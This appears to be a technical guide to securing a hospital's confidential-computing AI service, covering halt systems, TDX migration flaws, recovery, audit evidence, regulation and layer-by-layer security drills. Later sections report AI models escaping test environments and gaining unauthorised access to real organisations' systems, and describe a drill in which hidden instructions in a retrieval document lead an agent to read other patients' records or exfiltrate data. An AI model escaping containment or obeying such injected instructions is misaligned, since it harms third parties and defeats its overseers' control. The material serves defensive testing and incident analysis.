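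OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Research runs now have no internet connection, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The central halt system is called Control Room, and OpenAI promises in *Control Room* to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

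凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends it the job's number. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The 35-second delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and is the same kind of delay that adds up to 37 hours in the example above. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, every request that depends on it is refused until it is working again.

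A job that must keep renewing its permission to run will stop when that permission expires, even if a shutdown command never reaches it. This also means that one fault in Control Room can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. Such a stoppage is tolerable in research but less so on a hospital ward. OpenAI's public services use a separate arrangement for taking models offline.

The hospital already has a simpler way to stop requests for its records, since every request passes through its own application. Two people on each shift should know how to do this, and a failover drill should include it.

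### Snapshots that undo a revocation

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's disk at one moment. Operators restore snapshots to recover from crashes and bad updates, but this also undoes any decisions saved to the disk since the snapshot. Suppose the key broker revokes a processor at 10:00 and crashes at 11:00. If an administrator restores the snapshot from midnight, the processor is approved again, even though nobody has attacked the broker's policy and every signature in the restored copy is valid.

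An attacker with the provider's administrative tools can do this deliberately by restoring an old disk, which is an ordinary administrative task. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent it, because the old copy decrypts with the same key. Replaying the contents of protected memory, by contrast, requires a hardware attack such as DDRop.

The broker can detect the problem only by using information stored outside the snapshot. One method is to number every policy change and have the hospital and the supplier each record the latest number. If the restored broker's last change is 208 and the hospital has recorded 212, the broker stays closed until it receives the four missing changes. The broker should check with both parties and use the higher number, since an attacker might have restored an old copy at one of them too. A public log, like the one for guest images, can serve the same purpose as long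 as the attacker can't also hide its newest entries.

Restoring a machine can also bring back keys that were replaced after the snapshot. If the snapshot includes memory, two machines started from it may produce the same "random" numbers, which can expose keys or let old evidence pass as new. It is safest never to restore the hospital's model server. Nothing in the VM is irreplaceable, so the provider can start a new one from the approved image. The new VM creates fresh keys and goes through attestation from the beginning.

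### Moving a running confidential VM

Cloud providers often move a running virtual machine to another server so that they can repair or update the first. An ordinary hypervisor copies the memory itself. With Intel's TDX the hypervisor can't read that memory, so version 1.5 of the TDX module added a protected form of live migration:

1. A small trusted helper VM on each server checks the other server's attestation and module version against a migration policy.
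2. The helpers exchange encryption keys that the two TDX modules have generated.
3. The source module encrypts the VM's memory, and the two hypervisors carry it across while the VM goes on running.
4. The VM stops briefly while the modules transfer the state of its processors and any memory that has changed.
5. The VM starts on the new server. Remaining memory can follow later.

Only one copy may run at a time, and the VM itself takes no part in the move.

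*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel's help in 2025. The team concentrated on changes since version 1.0. Live migration and support for nested virtual machines had added 34,862 lines of code to a module that every assurance on the platform depends on. Intel supplied source code and documents, and the team built a toolkit for trying out attacks on a real TDX server. The team also looked for flaws with automated code analysis, which found little, and with Google's Gemini model.

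They found five vulnerabilities, and the worst (CVE-2025-30513) gives a malicious hypervisor full control of a VM that has already passed attestation and received its secrets. The module can create a VM in two ways, by building a new one or by importing one from another server. The import can pause partway through so that the server can deal with urgent events. The attack uses that pause:

1. The attacker starts importing the victim's VM and floods the processor with interruptions until the import pauses after loading the VM's settings.
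2. During the pause, the attacker calls the function that builds a new VM, with debug mode switched on and one other setting deliberately invalid.
3. The function writes the debug setting, reaches the invalid one and stops with an error, but doesn't undo what it has written.
4. The import resumes without checking the settings again.

With debug mode on, the hypervisor can read the key that decrypts the migrated memory. The failed call also sets the VM's number of processors to zero, so the VM can't run normally, but the attacker can still build another copy from the decrypted data, or cancel the migration and use stolen passwords against the original VM. The attack needs only one server, because a hypervisor can start a migration from a machine to itself and never finish it.

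The other four flaws leak the module's own memory. In one of them, the module subtracts 8 from a count of remaining bytes without first checking that at least 8 remain. The count can't be negative, so if it is 0 it becomes

2³² − 8 = 4,294,967,288,

and the module goes on reading beyond the end of its data. Other limits cap the leak at 8 KB, but those bytes reveal values that the module relies on to resist further attacks. The remaining three use speculative execution, in which a processor guesses the result of a check and works ahead before it knows the answer. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, from which an attacker can recover small pieces of memory.

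| Flaw | Severity | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debug mode during import | 7.9 | A new state that blocks the building function once an import has begun |
| Reading beyond the end of the data | 4.4 | The check moved to before the loop |
| Three speculative reads | 4.1 each | Instructions that make the processor wait for the check in two cases, and a starting value for every pointer in the third |

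Intel sent the fixes to customers between September and December 2025, before the flaws became public on 10 February 2026. It then planned to update its attestation data so that a verifier can tell whether a server has the fixes. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its confidential VM customers. The review is good evidence about the code it covered, but it left out the helper VM, which wasn't ready, and a start-up component whose source code wasn't available. The team also listed eleven lesser bugs and possible improvements, which Intel may fix later.

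Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to confirm from the attestation report that migration is off until the fix is fully deployed, and then to check that the migration policy requires a recent enough version. Otherwise, the provider could legitimately move a VM to a server with known flaws.

The hospital should keep migration off permanently. It has a second site to carry the load during repairs, so migration mainly benefits the provider. A rule against debug mode isn't enough on its own, because the attack switches debug mode on after the hospital and the broker have checked. The release policy should therefore reject any VM that the provider could migrate.

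### Recovering in order

Suppose the provider discovers that an attacker has controlled the host's software at the first site for 12 days, on a server missing the latest firmware fix. The order of the repairs matters because some are useless or even harmful if made too early.

1. **Isolate.** The hospital stops sending records to the site and moves the work to the second one, unless that site has the same flaw. The provider cuts the server off from other machines and copies its logs before anybody restarts it.
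2. **Revoke.** The hospital and the broker remove the processor from their lists and withdraw the VM's certificates. Any password that works from elsewhere goes now too, because an attacker can use it without the server.
3. **Patch.** The provider repeats the routine for accepting a returned server, starting with the management controller.
4. **Re-attest.** The verifiers raise the minimum firmware version first. Otherwise the attacker could reinstall the old firmware and still pass.
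5. **Rotate keys.** The supplier encrypts the weights with a new key, and the new VM creates its own connection keys.
6. **Decide what leaked.** The hospital uses its own log to list every record that it sent to the server during the 12 days.

New keys come late in recovery because a machine that is still compromised would expose them to the attacker. As *TEE Anchor* notes, the processor's attestation keys change with each firmware update, so when the machine re-attests after an update, a verifier that requires the new version should reject reports signed with a key stolen earlier. This check fails if the attacker has extracted the root secret from which the processor derives those keys, as researchers did on AMD's Milan processors. In that case the hospital has to reject the processor permanently.

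The last step should assume the worst, because reading memory leaves no trace and finding nothing in the provider's logs is weak evidence that nothing was taken. If doctors asked 400 questions a day for 12 days, the hospital should assume that the attacker has the records behind all 4,800. The hospital can rely on its list of those questions because the log is on its own servers, which the attacker didn't control. The attacker needed to copy the weights only once, so the supplier should treat this version of the model as stolen, though a new key protects later versions.

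Administrators also need a way to start recovery that doesn't depend on the failed system. If the broker's disk key is stored in the broker, or if administrators log in through the service that has failed, nobody can start recovery. The hospital and the supplier should keep printed instructions and offline recovery keys, with each key split between two people.

### Replacing weakened cryptography

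Rotating keys doesn't help if the method that uses them is weak. The signature on the supplier's model was a toy case of RSA, a widely used public-key method. Its public number, 187, is 11 × 17. Anyone who finds those two factors can compute (11 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 160, then find the supplier's private number, 107, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 160 (3 × 107 = 321 = 2 × 160 + 1). Real RSA is safe only while its public number is too large to factor.

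That limit is moving. Researchers factored a 768-bit RSA number in December 2009 and an 829-bit one in February 2020. Keys of 1,024 bits now count as too weak. Most current RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits, so the urgent task is to find shorter keys left in old equipment.

In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, and they haven't published their methods. They also say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers too, don't share these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years early.

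The replacements are open to doubt too. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a separate Anthropic result that week weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main new standards. Anthropic said its method doesn't break either one in practice, but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in both over the long run. The US National Security Agency (NSA) therefore stresses being able to replace an algorithm as much as choosing a strong one. It tells operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they can't update.

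The hospital isn't bound by that advice, but the same list would be useful to it.

| Where the hospital depends on public-key methods | Who can replace them |
| --- | --- |
| Connection between its application and the VM | The hospital and the supplier, with a software update |
| Signatures on the model and the guidelines | The supplier, by signing again |
| Session between the driver and the GPU | NVIDIA |
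| Signatures on the processor's attestation reports | Intel or AMD, perhaps only in new processors |

The connection should come first, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's view that adversaries are already collecting such traffic. If patient records must stay secret for 30 years and the change takes two years, an encryption method that is broken at any time in the next 32 years will expose somebody's record. By contrast, a forged signature works only while somebody still accepts the old key. The last row of the table is a reason to ask about post-quantum attestation before signing a long lease on servers.

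Until one method has earned more confidence, the hospital can use an old and a new one together and derive the connection's key from both:

key = Hash(old method's secret || new method's secret).

An attacker then has to break both methods, although somebody who controls the VM can still read both secrets.

The change creates another way to force the application onto a weaker backup. If the application retries with the old method alone whenever a connection using both methods fails, an attacker on the network can block the stronger connections to trigger that retry. The hospital and the supplier control both ends of the connection, so they can update them on the same night and remove the old option.

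## What compliance evidence can and cannot show

The hospital's regulator will probably examine a file of logs, certificates, test reports and attestation results, rather than the servers themselves. Some person or program produced each item in that file, and if an attacker controlled the program, the attacker may have written the evidence.

Take the 12-day break-in at the first site. The provider's log for those days may show no unusual logins, but the host's software wrote that log while the attacker controlled it. Suppose the hospital had put the chance of a break-in at 10% before looking, and that nine in ten intruders with this much control would clean the log. A clean log then lowers the estimate only to

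(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.1%.

A record on a machine the intruder couldn't reach is much stronger evidence. If it would reveal four in five break-ins, finding no sign of one lowers the estimated probability of a break-in to about 2.2%.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who produces it | When it goes stale | Compromise that would falsify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy | The provider's managers | As soon as practice departs from it, which may be the first day | None needed, because the text stays the same whatever happens below |
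| Periodic audit | An outside auditor, largely from material that the provider supplies | At the next relevant change, which may go unnoticed for a year | The control plane or host that produced the material |
| Continuous monitoring | Software that reads settings and events | Within minutes | The kernel or control plane that answers the software |
| Attestation | The processor, with a signature | When the machine changes after the measurement, or somebody finds a flaw in what it runs | The processor's firmware or signing keys |

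The word "attestation" can mislead a buyer. RAND's guide uses it both for hardware evidence and for documents that record a model's approved use and support annual reviews. A supplier that offers "attestations" may therefore mean signed forms rather than hardware evidence.

Audits go out of date quickly. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional method, in which staff take screenshots of cloud settings and compile them for the auditor. This typically takes more than 100 hours of work per audit, and any change before submission can make the result wrong. If there is a 5% chance each week that someone changes a setting the auditor checked, the chance that none has changed after six months is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%.

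Auditors also work from samples. An auditor who inspects 25 of a provider's 2,000 servers has about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of them. The chance that the sample includes the hospital's own server is 1.25%. Attestation is better here because it describes the particular machine the hospital is about to use.

Bandara and colleagues propose replacing periodic audits with automated probes that check settings continuously, using short-lived, read-only credentials. The probes never access prompts or source code. The system would also search usage records for AI tools that staff had installed without telling anyone. Continuous checks would largely solve the problem of stale evidence, but the probes still rely on the provider's control plane to report whether a setting is on, and a compromised control plane can report falsely at every check.

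Attestation avoids that dependency, but it can't show who has a key to the server room. Someone who gets in briefly with an interposer can defeat it, so the hospital still needs an auditor to check the physical controls. An auditor who opens the cage and compares the memory modules with a list has better evidence than one who reads the provider's visitor log. *When Agents Handle Secrets* treats attestation results as input to audits and lists their use under the EU's AI and finance rules as an open problem.

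### Inherited controls

A hospital that rents servers doesn't guard the building or replace failed disks. Its compliance file says that the cloud provider does, and refers to the provider's certificate. These are inherited controls. They save a great deal of duplicated work, but a gap opens when each party assumes that the other covers a risk. The hospital's service could easily have three:

- The provider assumes that a customer with a dedicated server chooses its start-up settings. The hospital assumes that the provider does, because the hospital has no access to them. The IOMMU stays off.
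- The supplier assumes that the key broker's operator will stop accepting a guest image once somebody publishes a flaw in it. The operator is waiting for the supplier's instruction.
- The provider rents its data centre from another company. Its certificate covers its own staff but not the landlord's, who can also reach the racks.

The certificate may disclose such gaps. Reports under SOC 2, a common audit standard for cloud services, usually list the controls that customers must perform themselves. They can also exclude subcontractors. Somebody at the hospital has to read those pages rather than just file the certificate.

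A simple table prevents most of this by listing, for each control, one party that performs it, another that checks it, and the record that proves it was performed. A blank cell is a gap, and a cell with two names under "performs" usually is too.

Third parties caused a third of financial firms' IT failures in the first annual report under DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience for the sector (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Under DORA, a firm can use a supplier's controls but remains responsible for them. One IT provider questioned DORA's contract terms because it was already subject to NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, answered that DORA takes precedence for financial firms and that they remain fully responsible.

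### Making records survive

A machine should send each log entry to another computer as soon as the entry is written. An intruder often needs time after getting in to take over the logging program, and the entries from that time may be the most useful in an investigation. If the machine sends its log every hour, the intruder can delete up to an hour of entries. The receiving computer should accept new entries but no changes or deletions, and it needs different administrators from the sending machine.

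Chaining the entries makes later changes detectable. Each chain value is the hash of the one before it joined to the new entry, just as in a TPM's registers. With the toy hash from measured boot (multiply by 10, add, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97), a short log looks like this:

| Entry | Contents | Chain value | Chain value if an intruder changes the second entry to 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
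| 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 7 | 26 | 27 |
| 3 | 60 | 29 | 39 |

The chain is useless if the intruder controls the only copy, because anyone can change an entry and recompute the later values. Another party therefore has to hold some of the values. If the hospital sends its latest chain value to the supplier every ten minutes, and the supplier received 26 after the second entry, a log that gives 27 at that point must be false.

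The supplier must not learn about patients this way. A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input, and "Doctor 12 opened record 4411" is easy to guess. Each entry should therefore include a long random number, which stays in the hospital's log.

Signatures show which machine wrote an entry, but an intruder who takes over the machine can use its signing key to rewrite old entries too. One remedy is to give every entry its own key. The machine computes a tag from the entry and the current key, replaces the key with Hash(key), and deletes the old one. The hospital keeps the first key offline, so it can recompute all the others and check every tag. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 can forge that entry and later ones, but would have to reverse the hash to get the key for entry 499.

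None of this ensures that new entries are true. An intruder who has taken over the machine can write false entries or stop writing them, so the machine should send an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, to make any gap noticeable. To detect false or missing entries, the hospital needs a second source, such as a separate count kept by its patient records database on a different server. If the database supplied 412 records on a day when the application logged 409 lookups, the hospital has to account for the difference.

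### What the AI Act asks about lower layers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also address data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Suggested ways to make a system robust include backup and fail-safe plans.

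The article doesn't mention hardware, firmware or host software. An attacker who rewrites a model's weights from a network card alters the model's outputs, so the general duty should cover that attack. It is less clear whether a cloud provider counts as an unauthorised third party on its own machines. A supplier could plausibly comply even if its design lets the provider read everything.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, also moved the dates from which Article 15 applies, to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. The August 2028 date probably applies to the hospital's service, if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

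The rules apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital that signs a contract now therefore has to include its own security requirements.

### What DORA asks

DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It doesn't apply to hospitals, but it is a better model for the hospital's contract than Article 15 because it covers lower layers and suppliers much more fully.

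| Subject | What DORA requires of a financial firm |
| --- | --- |
| Data | Protect its confidentiality and integrity "at rest, in use or in transit" |
| Hardware and firmware | Record, test, approve and verify every change |
| Shared causes of failure | Have ways to identify single points of failure |
| Backup systems | Make sure that activating them doesn't weaken security |
| Restored data | Restore it on systems separate from the original ones, and check its integrity |
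| Subcontractors | Assess whether a long chain would prevent proper monitoring |
| Suppliers of critical services | Obtain unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit |

The phrase "in use" matters most for AI because confidential computing protects data in use. But DORA doesn't require it, and a firm could try to meet the duty with access controls and a trusted operator. A more detailed standard under DORA, the European Union's *Article 12 Logging* (2024), requires firms to define which events they log, how long they keep the logs and how they secure them.

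The audit rights have limits in practice. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance, which might be only a certificate. The provider has less reason to ask for this when the server is dedicated to one customer. *Audit frequency limitations* (2025) records a question to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, about whether a contract may cap audits at, for example, one a year. The hospital should reject any cap that would prevent an extra audit after a break-in.

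Being subject to strict rules is also weak evidence of good security. The European Central Bank's latest review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of the banks it covered (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks as AI threats loom*).

EU supervisors can directly oversee the most important technology suppliers, but their control over cloud providers could still be limited, Clancy and Pielichata report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026). Regulators suggested at a Paris conference on 2 December that this oversight may eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

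### NIST's unfinished work

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that the project changed its title in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

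The project plans separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. They are meant to protect components such as model weights and configuration settings. So far NIST has published a concept paper and, in January 2026, an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST (2026) describes that outline as a discussion draft for two later reports. The hospital's service needs the overlays for generative AI and single agents, which NIST hasn't published, so a supplier can't yet truthfully claim to comply with them. The general catalogue is available in the meantime.

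### Proof of which model answered

A customer could satisfy all these rules and still not know which model it was using. Zhou and colleagues call the missing property service integrity and define it with two conditions. For every request *x*,

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε and *c*(*S*, *x*) = π(τ(*x*)).

Here *S*(*x*) is the range of answers the service gives, with their probabilities, and *M*\*(*x*) is the same for the model in the contract. *D* measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest difference the customer accepts. The second condition requires the charge *c* to equal the published price π for the tokens τ the service actually used. At $10 per million tokens, a request that used 1,200 tokens should cost 1.2 cents. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model, or bill for 1,500 tokens.

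Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws clause by clause. None requires providers to let customers verify either condition, though several have a supply-chain clause that comes close.

| Framework | Nearest it comes to service integrity |
| --- | --- |
| OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications | Malicious components |
| MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI | Compromise of the supply chain |
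| The Cloud Security Alliance's threat list and testing guide | Malicious components |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | Components from third parties |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | General management controls |
| EU AI Act | Poisoned components used in training |
| China's rules for generative AI services | Security of training data and models |

A supply-chain rule addresses the risk that an outsider has corrupted the model, but it gives the customer no way to detect a provider that swaps one sound model for another. Research has also neglected this problem, since only 7 of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed deal with service integrity. The comparison didn't include DORA, whose audit rights would help a bank investigate, though an inspection can't prove which model answered on another day.

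The hospital can meet both conditions through its own design. Attestation already covers the model's identity, and the hospital has reviewed the code that counts tokens inside the VM. Zhou and colleagues also propose logs that record which model, configuration and policy produced each answer. The hospital's application can create these logs by adding the current measurement, usually 32 to 48 bytes, to every entry.

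### Naming the attacker

A supplier's claim that its model weights are secure is meaningless unless the supplier specifies which attackers they are secure against. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
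| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people for years, with up to $1 billion |

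The price of an attack can be a poor guide to its level on the scale. The parts for DDRop cost $159, which an amateur could afford, but the attacker also has to reach the server, so it is mainly an insider's attack and belongs at level 3. An insider with the board can forge the attestation, so to claim level 3 on rented servers, the supplier also needs evidence about the cage, the visits and the staff. Levels 4 and 5 are probably out of reach on ordinary rented servers, because a state could compel the provider to cooperate.

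RAND designed the levels for theft of weights. The hospital can describe attackers who target its records in the same way, but a level doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct or arrive on time. Attackers may also be able to do more with the same budgets than they could in 2024. The EU's three financial supervisors warned in August of growing cyber risks from advanced AI models, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

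A stated level is still only a claim, and it is hard to check. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, so buyers shouldn't assume two auditors would test a level the same way.

### The hospital's evidence file

The table's first six rows are the assurances from the hospital's matrix. The last row is the physical condition that the first three depend on.

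| Assurance | Main evidence | Who produces it, and who keeps a copy | When it goes stale | Who could falsify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody outside the supplier can read the weights | Record of every key release, with the attestation behind it | Key broker, copy to the supplier | When a machine restarts, or somebody finds a flaw in it | Whoever controls the processor's keys or the broker |
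| Nobody outside the hospital can read a record while the model works on it | The hospital's own attestation checks | Hospital, chain values to the supplier | After an hour, or when somebody finds a flaw | Whoever controls the processor's keys or the hospital's application |
| Every answer comes from the approved model version | Measurement in each log entry, with the signed approval | Hospital, chain values to the supplier | With each new version | The same |
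| Nobody can alter the backup unnoticed | Result of checking a restored copy | The separate hospital computer that holds the key, copy to an auditor | With the next backup | Whoever controls that computer |
| Every lookup leaves an entry | Chained log and the database's count | Two hospital servers, chain values to the supplier | Within a minute | Whoever controls both servers |
| A doctor gets an answer within thirty seconds | Response times | Hospital's application, copy to the provider | Within minutes | Whoever controls the application |
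| Nobody opens the server without permission | Inspection report and list of visits | Auditor and provider, copy to the hospital | At the next visit | The provider's management |

The provider's software produces none of the evidence in the first six rows, so an attacker who takes over the host can't rewrite that evidence. The last row is the weakest because its evidence may be a year old and the party being checked controls physical access. Unannounced inspections would help, as would a camera that sends its pictures straight to the hospital.

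The file should also include the latest drill result for each row, because the other records show what happened in normal operation and may reveal little about how the service behaves when a layer fails.

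## Testing by compromising one layer at a time

In an ordinary penetration test, testers try to break in from outside. If they fail, the hospital still doesn't know what an intruder could reach after getting in. In a layer-by-layer drill, the testers start with full control of one layer and try to break the assurances that should hold even when that layer is compromised.

1. Choose one column of the hospital's matrix. Before the drill, write down which assurances should hold and which should fail.
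2. Give the testers everything that an attacker in control of that component would have, including passwords and documentation.
3. Replace the real assets with decoys, such as invented patients with unusual names and a harmless model whose weights contain a known pattern.
4. Let the testers attack for a fixed time while the usual staff, who don't know the date, run the service.
5. Compare each result with the prediction, and record when anybody noticed the attack.

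Testers should record detection separately, because one organisation can catch an attack that another misses. CISA's red teams, staff who play the attacker, gained control of whole network domains at two critical infrastructure organisations. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), only one detected and contained the first intrusion.

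The testers should also run each attack on a system where they expect it to succeed. If they can't find a decoy record in the memory of an ordinary server, their failure to find one in a confidential VM is little evidence that the VM protects its memory.

The hospital needs the provider's consent for all this, so the contract should include it. If the Kubernetes cluster is shared, the provider should set up a separate one for the drill.

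### Keeping a drill contained

A security test can itself do damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

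Before each drill, somebody should therefore try to reach an outside address from the test environment, whatever the other party says about its settings. That check isn't sufficient, because an environment can pass it and still have an unknown flaw that lets a model out. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment through such a flaw and reached systems at Hugging Face. A person outside the drill should also watch the traffic and be able to cut the connection.

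### Five drills for the hospital

| Drill | Setup | Expected result | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host administrator | The testers control the host and its hypervisor while the VM answers questions about invented patients | They find no readable decoys in memory, on disks or in network traffic. They can stop the server, and the second site takes over | A decoy name or the weight pattern turns up in anything they copy |
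| Cluster administrator | The testers get an administrator's Kubernetes account | The VM refuses their commands, and the broker gives no key to an altered image or policy. They can delete the pod, and the second site takes over | A command runs inside the VM, an altered pod gets a key, or a decoy record appears in the logs |
| Poisoned retrieval document | The testers hide instructions in one passage of a test guideline store, which the supplier then signs | The application refuses to look up other patients and removes links from the answer. The advice may be wrong | The agent reads a second patient's record, or a request reaches the testers' web address |
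| Stolen attestation key | In a separate copy of the service, the testers can sign any attestation report they like | Reports from unlisted processors fail. Reports naming a listed processor pass until the hospital and the broker remove it | The application or the broker accepts an unlisted or removed processor |
| Verifier outage | The testers block every copy of both verifiers, then start a new machine | The new machine gets no key or records. The application uses machines that passed within the last hour, then offers only the guideline search | A record goes to the new machine, or to any machine after the hour |

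In the host drill, a "Holds" entry in the matrix doesn't cover side channels, so the testers should try published side-channel attacks separately. Until the supplier replaces the vocabulary lookup that TDXRay exploits, they should predict that this attack will expose prompts. If it doesn't, they should suspect a fault in their own setup before they credit the defence.

In the second drill, the testers should delete the pod under a simulated full load, because at a quiet hour the second site might pass even with far too few GPUs. They shouldn't use their account to become root on the host, because nobody could then tell which layer had caused a failure.

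The poisoned document test needs two runs. In the first, a script replaces the model and requests the forbidden lookups directly, because a model that ignored the hidden instructions would conceal a weakness in the application's checks. The second uses the real model and many different wordings of the instructions. This drill will probably expose a weakness in the hospital's design. The guideline passage beside each recommendation would also come from the poisoned store, so it would confirm a false dose. A pharmacist should therefore approve every dose that changes from one week's store to the next.

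In the fourth drill, the copied service trusts an extra root key made for the test, and the testers hold its private half, so nobody has to steal a real attestation key. The extra root key must never be added to the live verifiers, because anyone who obtained the private half could then forge reports. According to the matrix, the first three assurances will fail, so the drill mainly measures how quickly somebody notices. One warning sign would be a key release when neither site had restarted a machine. Splitting the key to the weights between two organisations doesn't help, because both would accept the same forged report.

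In one version of the outage drill, the verifier should refuse a machine and the testers should block the refusal. The application should still stop using the machine within an hour of its last successful check. The hospital should also ask doctors afterwards what they did without the model, because anyone who typed a patient's name into a public chatbot sent it past every boundary in the design, and the service's logs wouldn't show it.

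### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the hospital runs 30 comparable drills and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 30 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%,

so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. For larger numbers of drills, 3 divided by the number gives nearly the same answer.

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
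| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At four drills of one kind a year, reaching 30 would take seven and a half years, and the hospital would have replaced much of the service by then. A script could automate some attempts, such as offering the broker an altered image every night, which would reach 299 in about ten months. But the same software will nearly always treat the same image the same way, so 299 identical attempts provide little more evidence than one. The script has to vary the image, the policy and the order of events.

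The limit also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. It is the failure rate for one drill, but an attacker can keep trying. If 100 different attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A single failure is much more informative, since it proves that a "Holds" in the matrix is wrong. After the repair, the count of passes should restart from zero, because the earlier passes came from testing a different system.

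### A partly contained intrusion at Anthropic

An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 gives some evidence of what can stay secure when outside business software is compromised. Cathedral, a security startup, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, reports that the agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in software that Anthropic and other companies buy for administrative and sales work.

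The researchers reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had accessed a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they didn't reach customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. It also said Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the outside products.

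Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about what this means. In its draft report, Cathedral argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat the result as a warning. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, didn't fully follow the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Washington Post. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he called the risk common.

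The boundary around the weights seems to have held, but this is weak evidence of its strength. The list of what stayed safe comes from Anthropic, and testers who limit their own access may stop before they have tried every route in. Detection was also partial. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

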